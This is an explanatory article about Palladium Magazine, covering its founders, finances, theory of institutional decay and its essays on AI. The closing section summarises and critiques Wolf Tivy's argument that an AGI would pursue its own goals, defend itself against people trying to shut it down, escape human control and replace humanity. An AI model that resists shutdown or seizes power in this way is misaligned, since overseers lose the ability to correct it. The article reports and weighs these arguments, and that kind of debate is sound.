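# Palladium Magazine: its theory of government and its essays on AI

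## Who runs Palladium, who pays for it and who writes for it

Palladium is a San Francisco magazine about government and society. Jonah Bennett and Wolf Tivy founded it in 2018, and Samo Burja is now its editor-in-chief. Its editors call their subject "governance futurism", by which they mean studying how governing institutions fail and designing better ones. The founding essay argued for a successor to liberalism that would keep liberalism's achievements. The magazine also publishes reporting, and has covered the surveillance state in Xinjiang, the disorder in Venezuela and the global elite at Davos. Its essays on artificial intelligence include Tivy's 2023 argument that AI will probably kill us.

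Those essays are written for readers who already know some terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though Palladium's writers differ over the exact definition. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, actually want. The rationalists are a community that formed around the forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and are a major source of money for AI safety work. "Tech right" is a loose label for technologists, investors and writers who combine enthusiasm for technology with right-wing or anti-establishment politics.

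### Founders and editors

The magazine dates from September 2018, according to Flux's *Jonah Bennett*, a short biography of one of the two founders. Bennett had spent four years in national security journalism and a brief time at a think tank, and wanted to address what he saw as a shortage of responsible, high-quality work in the media. Tivy, the other founder, had trained as a mechanical engineer in Canada and worked on fuel cells before deciding that engineering was not what held progress back.

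Tivy told the story at more length to the podcaster Will Jarvis in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy* (24 May 2021). He and Bennett were from Vancouver, as were many of the magazine's best writers. Tivy's theory is that ambitious families from the American East Coast and elsewhere move to Vancouver, which he considers an unambitious city, and their children grow up with large interests and no institution to attach them to. Some of these young people found one another, partly over the internet, and formed a network that talked about government. They considered options such as a company or a political movement, but settled on intellectual work because, in his words, "we actually don't know what we're doing with running a civilization". Palladium was to be the network's flagship. Tivy wanted it to stand outside the mainstream view without joining the fringe that he thought dominated the alternatives.

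The American Governance Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes Palladium, existed before the magazine. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), a collection of its annual tax returns for 2018 to 2023, gives 2017 as the year it was formed. In 2018 Tivy was president and worked about 20 hours a week, Bennett was secretary and treasurer and worked five, and two other directors worked one hour each. Nobody drew a salary. The foundation spent $12,000 that year on launching the magazine. In 2019 both founders went full time, and the foundation paid Tivy $35,417 and Bennett $16,314.

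Bennett was the first editor-in-chief. He held the post in August 2019, when the journalist Hannah Gais published an article in the news site Splinter about messages from a private white nationalist email list. The article concerned his previous job as a reporter at the Daily Caller, a conservative news site that Tucker Carlson co-founded. The progressive watchdog Media Matters summarised Gais's findings in *The Daily Caller has published white supremacists, anti-Semites, and bigots* (2018, since updated several times). According to this summary, Bennett often took part in the email list, and his messages described using his position to get far-right views into the Daily Caller. In one he wrote that the conservative movement was "extremely vulnerable to outside subversion". The National Memo's *Leaked E-Mails Show Links Between Racist Networks And ‘Mainstream’ Conservatives* also covers Gais's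 article and describes Bennett as one of several links she drew between right-wing media and white nationalists.

Bennett told Splinter that he had "never been a white nationalist" and said he had "hammed it up in sometimes regrettable and cynical ways" to match the mood of the list. In the remarks that Media Matters quotes, he does not address the separate allegation that he carried far-right views into the Daily Caller's coverage. He left the Daily Caller in January 2018, eight months before Palladium began, and Media Matters makes no allegations about anything Palladium printed.

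The American Governance Foundation still employed Bennett full time in 2020 and paid him $45,833. That is eleven-twelfths of Tivy's $50,000, so if the two men were on the same salary, Bennett's pay stopped about a month before the year ended. The 2020 return also names a second treasurer, Christopher Robotham, which suggests a handover during the year, and Bennett is not on the list of officers for 2021. By the May 2021 podcast, Tivy was editor-in-chief, and he told Jarvis that the editorial team was himself and a colleague named Ash, also from Vancouver.

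Flux describes Bennett as a former editor-in-chief but gives no date or reason for his departure. The emails may have contributed, but the gap of more than a year makes a quick dismissal less likely. A shortage of money could also explain his departure. The foundation took in $57,764 in 2020, spent almost three times as much, and finished the year with $30,206, which would not have covered one of the two founders' salaries.

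Burja founded Bismarck Analysis, a research and consulting firm, and was on the foundation's board by 2021. He took over as editor-in-chief some time after the May 2021 podcast, probably after 2023. The foundation's tax return for 2023 lists him as an unpaid director working three hours a week, and Tivy as its president working 40. Three hours is very little for the editor of a weekly publication, though the return records positions at the foundation, not at the magazine. Tivy remains on the editorial board as editor-at-large.

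### Publishing, ownership and money

Palladium publishes new long-form articles on its website each week, free to read and without advertisements. Members pay for a subscription that includes a quarterly print edition and invitations to events. Each print issue collects articles around a theme. The first issues, in 2021, covered governance futurism, industrial society, modern China and the cultivation of elites. Later titles include *Silicon Nemesis* in December 2023 and *After Populism* a year later. A design firm, Asimov Collective, commissions the art, and Hemlock Printers prints the copies. Palladium kept to four issues a year through 2024 but announced only three in 2025.

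Palladium's articles are free and carry no advertising, so the magazine depends on donations. It says its money comes from readers and philanthropic grants. Donations are tax-deductible because the American Governance Foundation is a public charity, and the foundation's tax returns show how the amounts have changed.

| Year | Revenue | Total spending | Spending on Palladium | Net assets at year end |
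|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $154,036 | $12,409 | $12,000 | $141,627 |
| 2019 | $82,829 | $85,939 | $85,939 | $138,517 |
| 2020 | $57,764 | $166,076 | $166,076 | $30,206 |
| 2021 | $848,763 | $339,489 | $339,489 | $539,480 |
| 2022 | $1,628,696 | $935,861 | $526,441 | $1,232,315 |
| 2023 | $599,088 | $1,131,123 | $661,497 | $503,474 |

These figures cover the whole foundation, whose only project until 2022 was the magazine. That year the foundation launched the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Chinese documents of historic or strategic value, and it spent $172,176 on the center in 2023. A smaller project, Refactoring American Statecraft, holds meetings and workshops on foreign policy. Palladium remained the largest expense, at a little under three-fifths of the foundation's spending in 2022 and 2023.

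Much of the recovery after 2020 came from a few large gifts. In 2021 one donation of securities, worth $292,473, made up about a third of the year's revenue. In 2022 two donations of cryptocurrency, worth $792,441 and $50,000, made up just over half. Public copies of the returns do not identify the donors. It is also hard to tell how much readers contribute. The foundation attributed $104,455 of its 2021 revenue to the magazine programme, perhaps mostly from memberships, but left that entry blank for the next two years. If the 2021 figure is a fair guide, subscribers alone could not pay for Palladium at close to its present size.

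The foundation's rise in revenue in 2022 did not last. In 2023 it spent $532,035 more than it received and covered the difference from savings. For 2024, the nonprofit database Impala lists revenue of $334,300 against a budget of $575,300. Those figures would fit the trend, but they come from a summary written by a language model and need checking against the foundation's tax return.

On 23 January 2026 Palladium announced that a donor called Pardon would underwrite the magazine's work that year, including its twentieth print issue, *Noblesse Oblige*. On its About page Palladium calls this "a major gift" and thanks Pardon for securing another year of "independent, rigorous work". It doesn't give the amount or describe the donor there, so a reader cannot tell from the page whether Pardon is a company, a foundation or something else, or what interest it might have in the magazine's subjects.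 The omission is noticeable because Palladium writes about who holds power and how.

Bismarck Analysis, the other important partner, helps with the magazine's daily operations, editorial work and social media. Burja edits the magazine, founded Bismarck, and has sat on the board of the charity that owns the magazine. Small publications often work like this, and the arrangement may well save money. But if money passes between the charity and Bismarck, the charity's board has to judge a contract with a company that belongs to someone close to it.

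The American Governance Foundation requires directors to disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of the decisions concerned. The board that applies this rule had four voting members in 2023, of whom the foundation counted one as independent, down from two the year before. In its returns for 2021, 2022 and 2023, the foundation answered "no" when asked about reportable business dealings with its directors or with companies in which they held 35% or more. Bismarck's work may have begun later, cost too little to report, or been free.

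### Writers, politics and the rationalist connection

The magazine takes outside submissions and makes grants for research and reporting. Its contributors come from varied professions. They include Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy; Liv Boeree, who was a professional poker player before she turned to effective altruism and the risks of technology; and Razib Khan, who writes about genetics and ancient populations. The print issues have also included interviews with people further from politics, such as Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Pietro Boselli, a model and mechanical engineer.

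A list like this is not enough to determine the magazine's politics. Palladium calls itself non-partisan, and legally it has to be, because American law forbids charities of its type to campaign for candidates. The foundation reported no campaigning or lobbying in any year from 2019 to 2023. The magazine still has strong opinions, which the law allows.

Palladium clearly overlaps with the tech right. It is based in San Francisco, is impatient with existing institutions, has taken large gifts in cryptocurrency and admires people who build things. But the views Tivy described to Jarvis in 2021 would be unusual in much of that camp. He called himself something of an environmentalist, which he attributed to growing up among the old forests and clearcuts of British Columbia. He blamed globalization for breaking a settlement between American classes that had held since the New Deal, and said the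 rich had kept getting richer since it broke. He also disliked the careerism of a country where "everyone wants to be a founder", because he thought it left people unable to form lasting loyalties. Tivy was editor-in-chief at the time, so his views are fair evidence of the magazine's outlook then, but weaker evidence of its outlook under Burja.

Established institutions have read Palladium. It says that *The Atlantic*, *Foreign Affairs*, *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times*, among others, have featured or cited its work, and it is a partner of the World Economic Forum's Strategic Intelligence platform. The American Governance Foundation's tax returns also list the State Department and testimony to Congress. These are the publisher's own lists, and a citation may be hostile or trivial. Still, they make it hard to call Palladium a fringe publication, and avoiding that label was one of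 Tivy's aims.

Palladium is connected to the rationalists and effective altruists partly through what it publishes. Ben Landau-Taylor, for instance, has written articles for it criticising AI safety campaigners, most of whom belong to one community or the other. A more personal connection involves Leverage Research, a nonprofit research group in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many effective altruists resented its association with their movement. After the Splinter article of August 2019, some of them remembered Bennett as a former Leverage employee and believed that other people from Leverage had gone on to work at Palladium.

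Those recollections came from an online argument and included no job titles or dates, so they deserve less weight than a payroll record. They plausibly describe a small social world in which the same people changed employers, but they do not show that Leverage had any say in the magazine. The American Governance Foundation stated in its returns for 2021, 2022 and 2023 that it was not related to any other organization.

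## How Palladium thinks governments decay and recover

Palladium's theory is that capable founders build institutions, later generations lose the knowledge of how to run them, and the governing elite becomes too divided to repair them. In this theory, recovery starts outside the main institutions, in small groups that learn to govern and can step in when a crisis comes. Bennett, Tivy and Burja each wrote part of the theory, and no single essay contains all of it. Other contributors have applied similar ideas to roads, political parties and space travel.

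Palladium's theory starts from its founding essay, Bennett's *Towards the Post-Liberal Synthesis* (2018). Bennett used "liberalism" to mean individual rights, free markets, free speech, democracy and limited government, along with the international order built on them. He saw four possibilities: liberalism's troubles might be temporary, bad luck such as a lost war might bring it down, it might fail because of its own flaws, or people might find those flaws in time and replace it in an orderly way. Palladium chose to work on the fourth.

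Bennett called the replacement the post-liberal synthesis. It would keep liberalism's achievements, draw on critics from the left and right, and start from how power works in practice. It would be coherent enough for an elite to believe in, but its supporters would expect to replace it one day too. Bennett wrote that he had suspicions about liberalism's true flaws but left discussing them for later, so the essay is closer to a research plan than a case against liberalism.

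### Founders, successors and seeds

Burja sets out his account of decay in *Why Civilizations Collapse*, an essay he wrote in 2020 and Palladium reprinted in 2024. It focuses on what he calls social technology, meaning the laws, customs and forms of organisation that let large numbers of people work together. He thinks a few exceptional people design it, a view he calls great founder theory. His main reason is that new kinds of organisation often appear within one generation, which he considers too fast for gradual evolution.

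A founder then needs a successor with both the founder's skill and power. A pharaoh's son might understand diplomacy and famine prevention but lack the allies to keep his throne. Skill is hard to pass on because people never write much of it down. Large bureaucracies make this harder by splitting work into narrow tasks, so few employees see how the whole operation runs. Burja's example is FOGBANK, a classified material used in nuclear weapons. American government staff knew how to make it in the 1980s, but the National Nuclear Security Administration later spent ten years and millions of dollars working it out again.

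Institutions rarely admit to losses like this. They rely on healthier institutions, and the decay stays hidden until those fail too. In a full collapse, most large institutions disappear, and wealth, safety and knowledge decline. A collapse can be quick, as at the end of the Bronze Age, or slow. Burja describes Rome's economy as shrinking by about 1% a year for two hundred years, which would have left it at roughly 13% of its original size.

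He thinks something similar may have begun in the West. In Palladium's *The End of Industrial Society* (2021), he argues that the Industrial Revolution stopped before it was complete. Tivy, summarising the mechanism for Jarvis, said that industrialisation destroyed the older networks and institutions that industry depended on to produce capable people.

In *A New Golden Age of Governance*, Tivy (2021) says the American elite has lost its asabiyyah, a word the fourteenth-century Tunisian scholar Ibn Khaldun used for the solidarity that lets a group act together. In Ibn Khaldun's cycle, a ruling elite loses its asabiyyah and outsiders who have more of it take over. Tivy thinks better ideas will not help by themselves, because an idea needs powerful people in working institutions to carry it out. He told Jarvis that the break came in about 1973, when the generation trained before the Second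 World War was retiring, but said he had no single explanation for it.

Tivy puts his hope in "seed institutions", small independent organisations that develop a better way of working and survive while older ones falter. They need what Burja calls live players, people or close-knit groups who can do things they have not done before, unlike dead players, who follow a script. As these institutions grow, they find one another and form a movement, which the existing powers try to absorb. If the movement keeps its core intact, it can become the basis of the next political order. Tivy counts Palladium among these experiments.

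### Tivy's three problems

The new order would have three large problems to solve. The first is political engineering, the skill of designing institutions and keeping them working. The second is industrial development. Tivy thinks the West stopped only a small fraction of the way through it and could go much further with existing technology, for example by building cheap nuclear power and cities with fast public transport. The third is the environment, which he wants people to manage actively, for example by greening deserts, restoring soils and engineering the climate.

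He puts political engineering first because solving the other two problems depends on a government that can act on its decisions. He cites climate change as evidence, since the elite is closer to agreement on the environment than on the other two problems and has known about it for decades, yet has missed its goals. But climate policy would be hard even for a united elite, because each country gains when others cut emissions, and the people who would pay now are often not the ones who would benefit.

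Tivy's Palladium essay *Entrepreneurial Statecraft Gets the Goods* (2023) advises ambitious readers to take responsibility for a real problem instead of starting a cultural movement, because movements fill up with people who want rewards for imitating one another. A group might begin by running one local building or institution well, then use the trust and reputation it earns to take on larger ones, and eventually a city. Tivy gives the example of Robert Moses, who built his power in New York from a parks bureau.

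Tivy's main example is rocketry. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the mathematics of space travel, German amateurs built small rockets in the 1920s, and some of them went on to build the V-2 missile and then the rockets that reached the Moon. Tivy argues that public opinion hardly mattered at any stage. The story illustrates well how a small discipline can grow, but he picked a club that succeeded, and it grew large only when a government wanted weapons, so such groups may need the support of a strong state before they can build one.

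Movements have also changed how governments work. The environmental movement helped create the demand for the American laws that, in another Palladium writer's view, now stop the country from building. Tivy could fairly answer that the laws and courts had the lasting effect. A newer Palladium article, Oscar Campora's "A Movement Is Not Enough" (November 2026), is less dismissive of movements and describes a Brazilian party designed to give one institutional tools.

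### Why America struggles to build

That other writer is Brian Balkus, who joined the construction firm Kiewit in 2010. His Palladium essay *Why America Can’t Build* (2022) uses a series of projects to examine state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do.

| Project | Result | Balkus's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sepulveda Pass, Los Angeles: a 10-mile carpool lane | $1.6 billion, 55% over budget and more than a year late | Unknown utility lines, lawsuits and redesigns |
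| California high-speed rail, approved in 2008 | $44 billion over budget, with no track laid by 2022 | Too few public staff, and heavy use of consultants |
| Madrid metro, 1995 to 1999 | 39 stations and 35 miles of line at $65 million a mile | Simple repeated designs, up to six tunnelling machines, work around the clock |
| Loop 202 South Mountain Freeway, Arizona | $1.7 billion, finished in 2019 about three years sooner than usual | Early cooperation between contractor and engineer |
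| Oroville Dam, California | Main spillway working after 165 days, whole repair done in 18 months | Officials bypassed the usual rules in an emergency |

Balkus blames environmental law first. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires developers to study a project's effects before they can get permits, and California soon added a stricter law. The average federal impact statement takes four and a half years. Opponents can sue over these studies, and Balkus cites research finding that groups with no record of environmental advocacy filed 85% of the lawsuits under the California law. He also notes that spending per mile on interstate highways tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. The timing fits his argument, but many other things changed in those years.

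His second cause is weak public agencies. California's rail authority had fewer than 30 permanent employees at its peak to manage a $105 billion project. It paid its main consultant $427,000 per engineer, while a staff engineer cost $131,000. Consultants who bill by the hour have little reason to finish quickly, and an agency with so few experts cannot easily check their work. The authority accepted a bid from the Spanish-owned firm Dragados that was $500 million below its competitors' and relied on untested design changes. Dragados later abandoned nearly all of these changes as unworkable, and its section ran $800 million over budget.

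Balkus also blames union rules that require unnecessary workers. On New York's East Side Access tunnel, investigators found that the project needed only 700 of the 900 people on its payroll. He accepts that European countries combine strong unions with lower costs, so he objects only to how unions operate in parts of America.

Of the three causes, Balkus's evidence best supports the weakness of public agencies. On the Sepulveda project, federal investigators traced seven of the thirteen largest causes of delay to utility lines that nobody had found in advance, which was a failure of planning more than of environmental law. Balkus had a connection to the case through Kiewit, the contractor, which lost more than half a billion dollars on it. But Los Angeles Metro admitted to "deficiencies" in its management and paid Kiewit nearly $300 million. Oroville is weaker evidence because it was an emergency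 repair on an existing site, and Balkus gives its timetable but not its cost.

Parts of the essay conflict with Burja and Tivy. Balkus concludes that builders still know how to build. Dragados belongs to the company that built the Madrid metro, and American firms have built abroad at costs they could not match in New York or California. Burja had suggested that American workers and managers might have lost the ability to run assembly lines, and that outsourcing was a way of adapting to this. In construction, at least, it seems to be the public agencies that lack skill. Arizona also reformed without a new elite, by studying and copying what Texas had done. Tivy expects this kind of ordinary reform to fail.

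*Why America Can't Build* (2022), a New Zealand blog post with the same title as Balkus's essay, says that much of his account also applies to New Zealand. This supports his point about environmental law and makes explanations specific to America, such as the decline of its elite, less convincing.

### Two other explanations of decline

Samuel Hammond, the Canadian economist, blames the way Americans organise politics. In *Think Tanks Have Defeated Democracy* (2026), he argues that since the mid-1960s think tanks and advocacy groups have taken over work that political parties with large memberships used to do. They write policy, supply staff and organise support for bills. A small circle of donors funds them, and voters cannot remove them. Parties lose touch with the public, and voters come to feel that elections have little to do with what government does.

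Hammond also thinks philanthropy weakens state capacity. He points out that Sweden and Norway have few nonprofit employees and strong public programmes. But he says these programmes crowded out private providers. If so, a capable state made the nonprofit sector small rather than resulted from its being small. In Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Foundation for American Innovation’s Samuel Hammond* (2026), he acknowledges that independent think tanks bring intellectual diversity and new ideas.

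His argument is awkward for Tivy because Palladium is itself a seed institution and depends on donors. A seed institution is a small private organisation that hopes to shape government without asking voters first.

Marko Jukic, an analyst at Burja's firm Bismarck, blames decay on too much consumption. He argues in Palladium's *The Megaproject Economy* (2025) that the Industrial Revolution already gave rich countries enough to live on, and that they spent the surplus on indulgence and "fake jobs". He thinks this wears down people's discipline, and suspects it also makes them less willing to have children. He rejects AI as a substitute for the people not being born, partly because he thinks a society that cares about humanity should not solve its problems by replacing humans. He wants governments to organise the economy around enormous projects, above all settling space, because that work would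 never run out.

Jukic's main example is evidence against his argument. He calls South Korea the most industrially productive society in the world, yet it has one of the lowest birth rates, at about 0.75 children per woman. He says consumption must be responsible because births are also falling in less industrial countries such as India and Colombia. But birth rates in those countries could be falling for many other reasons, such as better schooling for girls and easier access to contraception.

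Jukic also wants to rank projects by how much human effort they demand, "the more, the better". A government that followed this rule would have little reason to control costs, and Balkus's cases show how badly American agencies already handle large projects. Jukic answers that a society committed to space would find the political will to remove waste. Wartime economies give his claim some support, but an enemy gave those societies a reason to focus.

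### Evidence and objections

Burja calls the idea that the Industrial Revolution has stopped "strikingly hard to defeat". One reason is that he can fit almost any evidence to it. He reads falling pollution as a sign of lost industry, when cleaner technology would also explain it. If intellectuals say nothing about decline, he can suggest that the people able to notice it have gone. Great founder theory is similarly hard to disprove, because it counts a leader as a live player when their company does something new and an agency as decayed when it fails.

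In his favour, Burja defines collapse partly in measurable terms and gives a date. He expects "a slow century of decline" to begin in about 2030. Steady gains in wealth, safety and technical complexity over the following decades would count heavily against him. He asks how anyone would know if real wealth per person had fallen by 1% a year for twenty years. That would be a loss of about 18%, which would probably show up in things like the size of homes and the number of cars. He also wrote in 2020 that there were few reasons for optimism beyond narrow progress in computer chips, but advances in AI since then have made that progress look much less narrow.

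The historical evidence also has gaps. Burja says Eurasia had about twelve dark ages and that a breakdown in social technology always came first, but he names only four and does not explain how he dated the two kinds of decline. A list of collapses also leaves out societies that lost knowledge and recovered it. On a smaller scale, the US government eventually relearned how to make FOGBANK, a material used in nuclear warheads.

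Readers on the forum LessWrong raised related complaints. One commenter on *Great Founder Theory* called the idea a new version of the "great man" theory of history and named Bell Labs as a successful institution that apparently owed little to a strong founder. Another partly defended the theory, arguing that the Mongol conquests might have gone very differently if Genghis Khan's parents had conceived a different child. That is a good argument that individuals matter, but it does not show that they design most social technology. A critic of *Functional Institutions are the exception* found mostly anecdotes in it. Burja replied that the post condensed a longer body of work and that readers needed the linked pieces for the evidence.

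Other scholars define and explain collapse differently. Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, according to Roman (2023) in *Theories and Models*, so the slow decline of Rome that Burja describes might not qualify. Luke Kemp blames inequality, corruption and over-expansion in *Goliath's Curse*, according to its publisher, Penguin. *The People's History of Collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, finds the same pattern in its own reading of the research and adds that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. If that is right, concentrating power in a new elite could make things worse. Burja's best answer is that wide participation also needs institutions that someone has to design.

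The strongest evidence of recent decline comes from construction. Balkus cites a review of 180 transit projects that found American ones cost nearly 50% more on average than those in Europe and Canada. He also cites research by the consultancy McKinsey showing that construction productivity has halved since the 1960s. Cost overruns are weaker evidence, because they are common everywhere. The website Internationalist Green New Deal says very large projects have performed poorly throughout the 70 years for which comparable data exist. The Channel Tunnel's construction went 80% over budget, according to the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, a worse overrun than Sepulveda's.

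The evidence for a general industrial collapse is weaker. American manufacturing output grew strongly from the early 1970s to 2007, though computers accounted for much of the growth, and it has been roughly flat for most of the time since. Balkus himself reports that productivity in building factories and other industrial sites rose 70% from the mid-2000s to 2015. These figures are consistent with a recent slowdown in manufacturing and serious trouble with public works, but not with a society that has been losing its industrial skills since 1973. Growing dependence on foreign suppliers, which output figures may miss, would not by itself show that the country has forgotten how to make things.

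Accountability is a harder problem for the theory. Tivy admires Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who he says "crushed his opposition", and he wants political groups to build bonds of trust that do not depend on outside law. He does not explain who would remove such a group if it governed badly. Another contributor, Peter Wei, has looked for an answer in Confucian thought, which he presents as an alternative to whistleblowing. Wei sees whistleblowing as a breakdown of trust and loyalty, but loyalty within a group gives little protection to people outside it.

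Tivy's supporters could fairly say that the present system is not very accountable either. Hammond's donors never face voters, and Burja thinks judges and civil servants now make most American law. A group that starts with a park or a city council also remains answerable to courts and voters, who can judge its results. These checks work while the group is small, but Tivy wants it to grow until it no longer needs anyone else's backing, and by then they would be weakest. Elections also solve part of Burja's succession problem, because they let a country replace a poor leader without waiting for that leader to choose a good successor.

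### Post-liberals, libertarians and accelerationists

Palladium and religious thinkers such as the Catholic political theorist Patrick Deneen both use the word "post-liberal". Both believe that liberalism is failing because of its own flaws, and both dislike an individualism that leaves people without lasting loyalties. But Bennett wanted a pragmatic doctrine that later generations would replace, and religious believers cannot easily treat their faith that way. Tivy argued in 2021 that nobody can create a new religion just because society needs one. Two years later he listed religion, alongside honour, clan and party discipline, among the things that might hold a political group together. He was valuing religion for its usefulness, which many believers would consider a poor reason to adopt one.

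Libertarians would agree with much of what Balkus says about permits and lawsuits, but he also wants a more capable state. It would include a public body that funds new building technology and creates a market for it, as NASA and the Defense Department once did for semiconductors. Tivy criticises the libertarian hope of founding new cities under friendlier laws, because the founders would own their city by contract and would depend on a government to enforce it. Jukic goes further, saying that free-market arguments describe an economy that governments ended a century ago.

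Technology accelerationists, who want innovation to move as fast as possible, share Palladium's enthusiasm for factories, nuclear power and space. Many others do too, and *The Builder Issue* in The New Atlantis lists complaints from people as different as the investor Peter Thiel and the journalist Ezra Klein that the West no longer builds. Palladium's writers differ from the accelerationists mainly in putting politics first. In *It's Time to Build for Good*, Wilks (2020) called building "intensely political" and said that America lacked an inspiring vision of what to build. Jukic thinks that growth without political reform only keeps a broken system going. An accelerationist could answer with one of Balkus's own examples, the Tesla factory in Austin, which is three times the size of the Pentagon and took 18 months to build under the existing political system.

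## Essays on whether humans can control advanced AI

Palladium's writers on government mostly assume that people will continue to govern. Tivy, who wrote much of the magazine's early work on AI, came to doubt this.

### Tallinn on regulating computing power

In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), Tivy interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had spent ten years studying the dangers of AI and funding work on them. Tallinn thought governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power. Algorithms are hard to monitor, but large groups of processors use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, even from a satellite. If AI began to get out of control, governments could control processors much as they control nuclear materials. Tallinn did not want governments to start regulating computing power yet,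 and was unsure whether it would ever be a good idea.

He expected more computing power to bring AGI closer even if the field still needed new ideas. Faster machines let researchers test ideas sooner, and AI might find some itself, much as evolution produced the human brain by running a simple process for a very long time. A sceptic at the AI company DeepMind once told him that AGI was at least 300 years away because each experiment took a week, but later dropped that estimate.

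Tallinn's median forecast for AGI was the 2040s, provided no other catastrophe came first, and he put the chance of it arriving within ten years at more than 1%. He thought governments' usefulness would depend on the timing. With ten years left, getting them up to speed was "pretty much hopeless". With 50 or 70, reformers could change institutions gradually and meet little resistance, because few other people plan so far ahead. Tivy concluded that preparing for AI would require better institutions and more state capacity.

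A limit on computing power would become less effective over time, since better algorithms need fewer processors to reach the same result. It could still delay advanced AI, and Tallinn's proposal concerns something inspectors can count. His confidence in the AI companies is harder to check. He vouched for the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, but he was a former investor director of DeepMind, according to Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020), a follow-up discussion with Tivy and Ash Milton.

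Palladium reprinted the interview in its twelfth print issue, *Silicon Nemesis*. In the announcement, Palladium (2023) said the interesting questions about AI were more about human nature and destiny than about science. Burja interviewed the musician Grimes for the issue, and Tivy contributed three essays. Some contributors were less impressed by AI. Milton warned readers about hype from companies and investors, and Ryan Khurana argued that faith in automation was causing society to invest too little in people.

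### Tivy's case that AGI would be deadly

Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, describes a dinner party where he told AI researchers, founders and investors that AI would probably kill everyone. He asked one guest what would happen if people had to fight an AI to shut it down. The guest treated the question as absurd and replied that only humans could have that kind of agency.

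Tivy uses "AGI" to mean a program that could do human intellectual work and would also form its own view of the world, reprogram itself and pursue its own goals without human help. It could also recognise anyone who threatened those goals and defend itself.

Tivy begins with the computer scientist John McCarthy's conjecture from the 1950s that people can describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Tivy thinks intelligence is a real and general ability because humans have mastered tasks as different as farming and military strategy, and because people have recognised it at least since Homer described the clever Odysseus. Some mathematical definitions of perfect intelligence are impossible to compute, but human intelligence is imperfect, and a program that used good approximations might still surpass it.

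He then argues that engineers could build AGI if somebody found the missing ideas. The ancient Greeks made the Antikythera mechanism, a set of gears that calculated the positions of the planets, but lacked the computers and mathematics to go much further. Modern engineers have walking robots and automated factories and, by some estimates, can buy as much computing power as a human brain has off the shelf. Tivy gives no date and says that someone might publish the right design tomorrow, or the field might stagnate for another twenty years.

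AGI could run an industry without people. Robots would work in the mines and factories and make their own parts, and companies would help because it would be profitable. Humans would keep only unproductive roles, such as owning property and receiving benefits. Tivy sees two ways they might keep even these roles. Humans could have some real power over the machines, or the machines could want to look after them.

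He expects both to fail. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error, switching off a faulty system, cleaning up and starting again. They cannot do that if the system is smarter than they are and fights back. A smarter system also finds more unintended ways to meet its goals, so making it safe gets harder as the mistakes get more dangerous. Controlling AI systems with other AI systems would be like depending on mercenaries, who eventually realise that they hold the power.

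Tivy's final, political premise is that a class without the power to enforce its position always loses it, and that war speeds this up. For example, the bureaucracies that mobilised whole countries for the world wars became the new regimes. Humans would become an expensive class with no function. An automated industry could also pollute the planet until people could not live on it, because its factories would depend only on the conditions inside them. The LessWrong post *The Control Problem* discusses a similar argument by the systems theorist Forrest Landry.

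The premises about computing and engineering establish only that AGI could exist, and the premise about industry establishes only that humans would become unnecessary. Tivy's conclusion that humans would die depends on the claims that nobody could correct a superhuman AI and that powerless groups always lose their place.

"Always" is too strong. Small children cannot defend themselves, yet most societies protect them. British monarchs have lost nearly all their power but still have their palaces. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. Tivy's example of the wartime bureaucracies shows that useful organisations gain power in a crisis, but it is little evidence of what happens to everyone else.

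He could reply that in each of these cases somebody powerful wants the weaker party to survive. Parents love their children, and strong countries often benefit from stable borders. Humans would need an AI to have some comparable reason for keeping them alive, and giving it one is the problem of alignment. A gap in power is therefore not enough for Tivy's conclusion, because humans could be powerless and still safe if alignment worked and lasted. *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, combines capability with three other conditions: the agent is unified, pursues goals and does not care about human welfare at all.

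### Why Tivy thinks alignment is impossible

In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Tivy argues that lasting alignment is impossible. A singleton is a single agent or authority that controls the world without rivals. Tivy says the original plan for AI safety, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, was to build a benevolent singleton that would stop anyone else from creating a dangerous AI. Its makers would have to give it good values, and it would then have to keep them and remain a single agent, neither of which Tivy thinks it could do.

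Values become outdated as they succeed, because acting on them changes the world that gave them meaning. He thinks liberty, for example, was a clearer idea in eighteenth-century America than it is now. Humans cope by letting their values change, but a singleton that let its own values change might stop protecting humans.

A large agent would also have to divide its work, and its parts would develop their own interests, as armies, industries and cities do. Outside enemies give such factions a reason to cooperate, but a singleton would have no such enemies. Tivy expects its parts to compete and sometimes fight, and he thinks war destroys any value that does not help the winner survive.

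Tivy's third argument is mathematical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, looked for AI designs that could provably keep their goals and cooperate with copies of themselves. Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem similarly limits when a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. These results make it hard for an AI to prove that an improved version of itself, reasoning in the same way, would be trustworthy. Tivy treats MIRI's failure to find such a design as evidence that none exists.

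He concludes that AGI would cause human extinction without producing a singleton. Competing artificial beings would replace humans and would still have wars, politics and religion. He also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an intelligent agent could stably pursue any goal. In his view, only values that help their holders survive can last. He calls the process that enforces this "Nature or Nature's God" and believes it is good because it created humans and everything they value. But the same process created plagues and parasites, and he admits that believing in its goodness takes a leap of faith.

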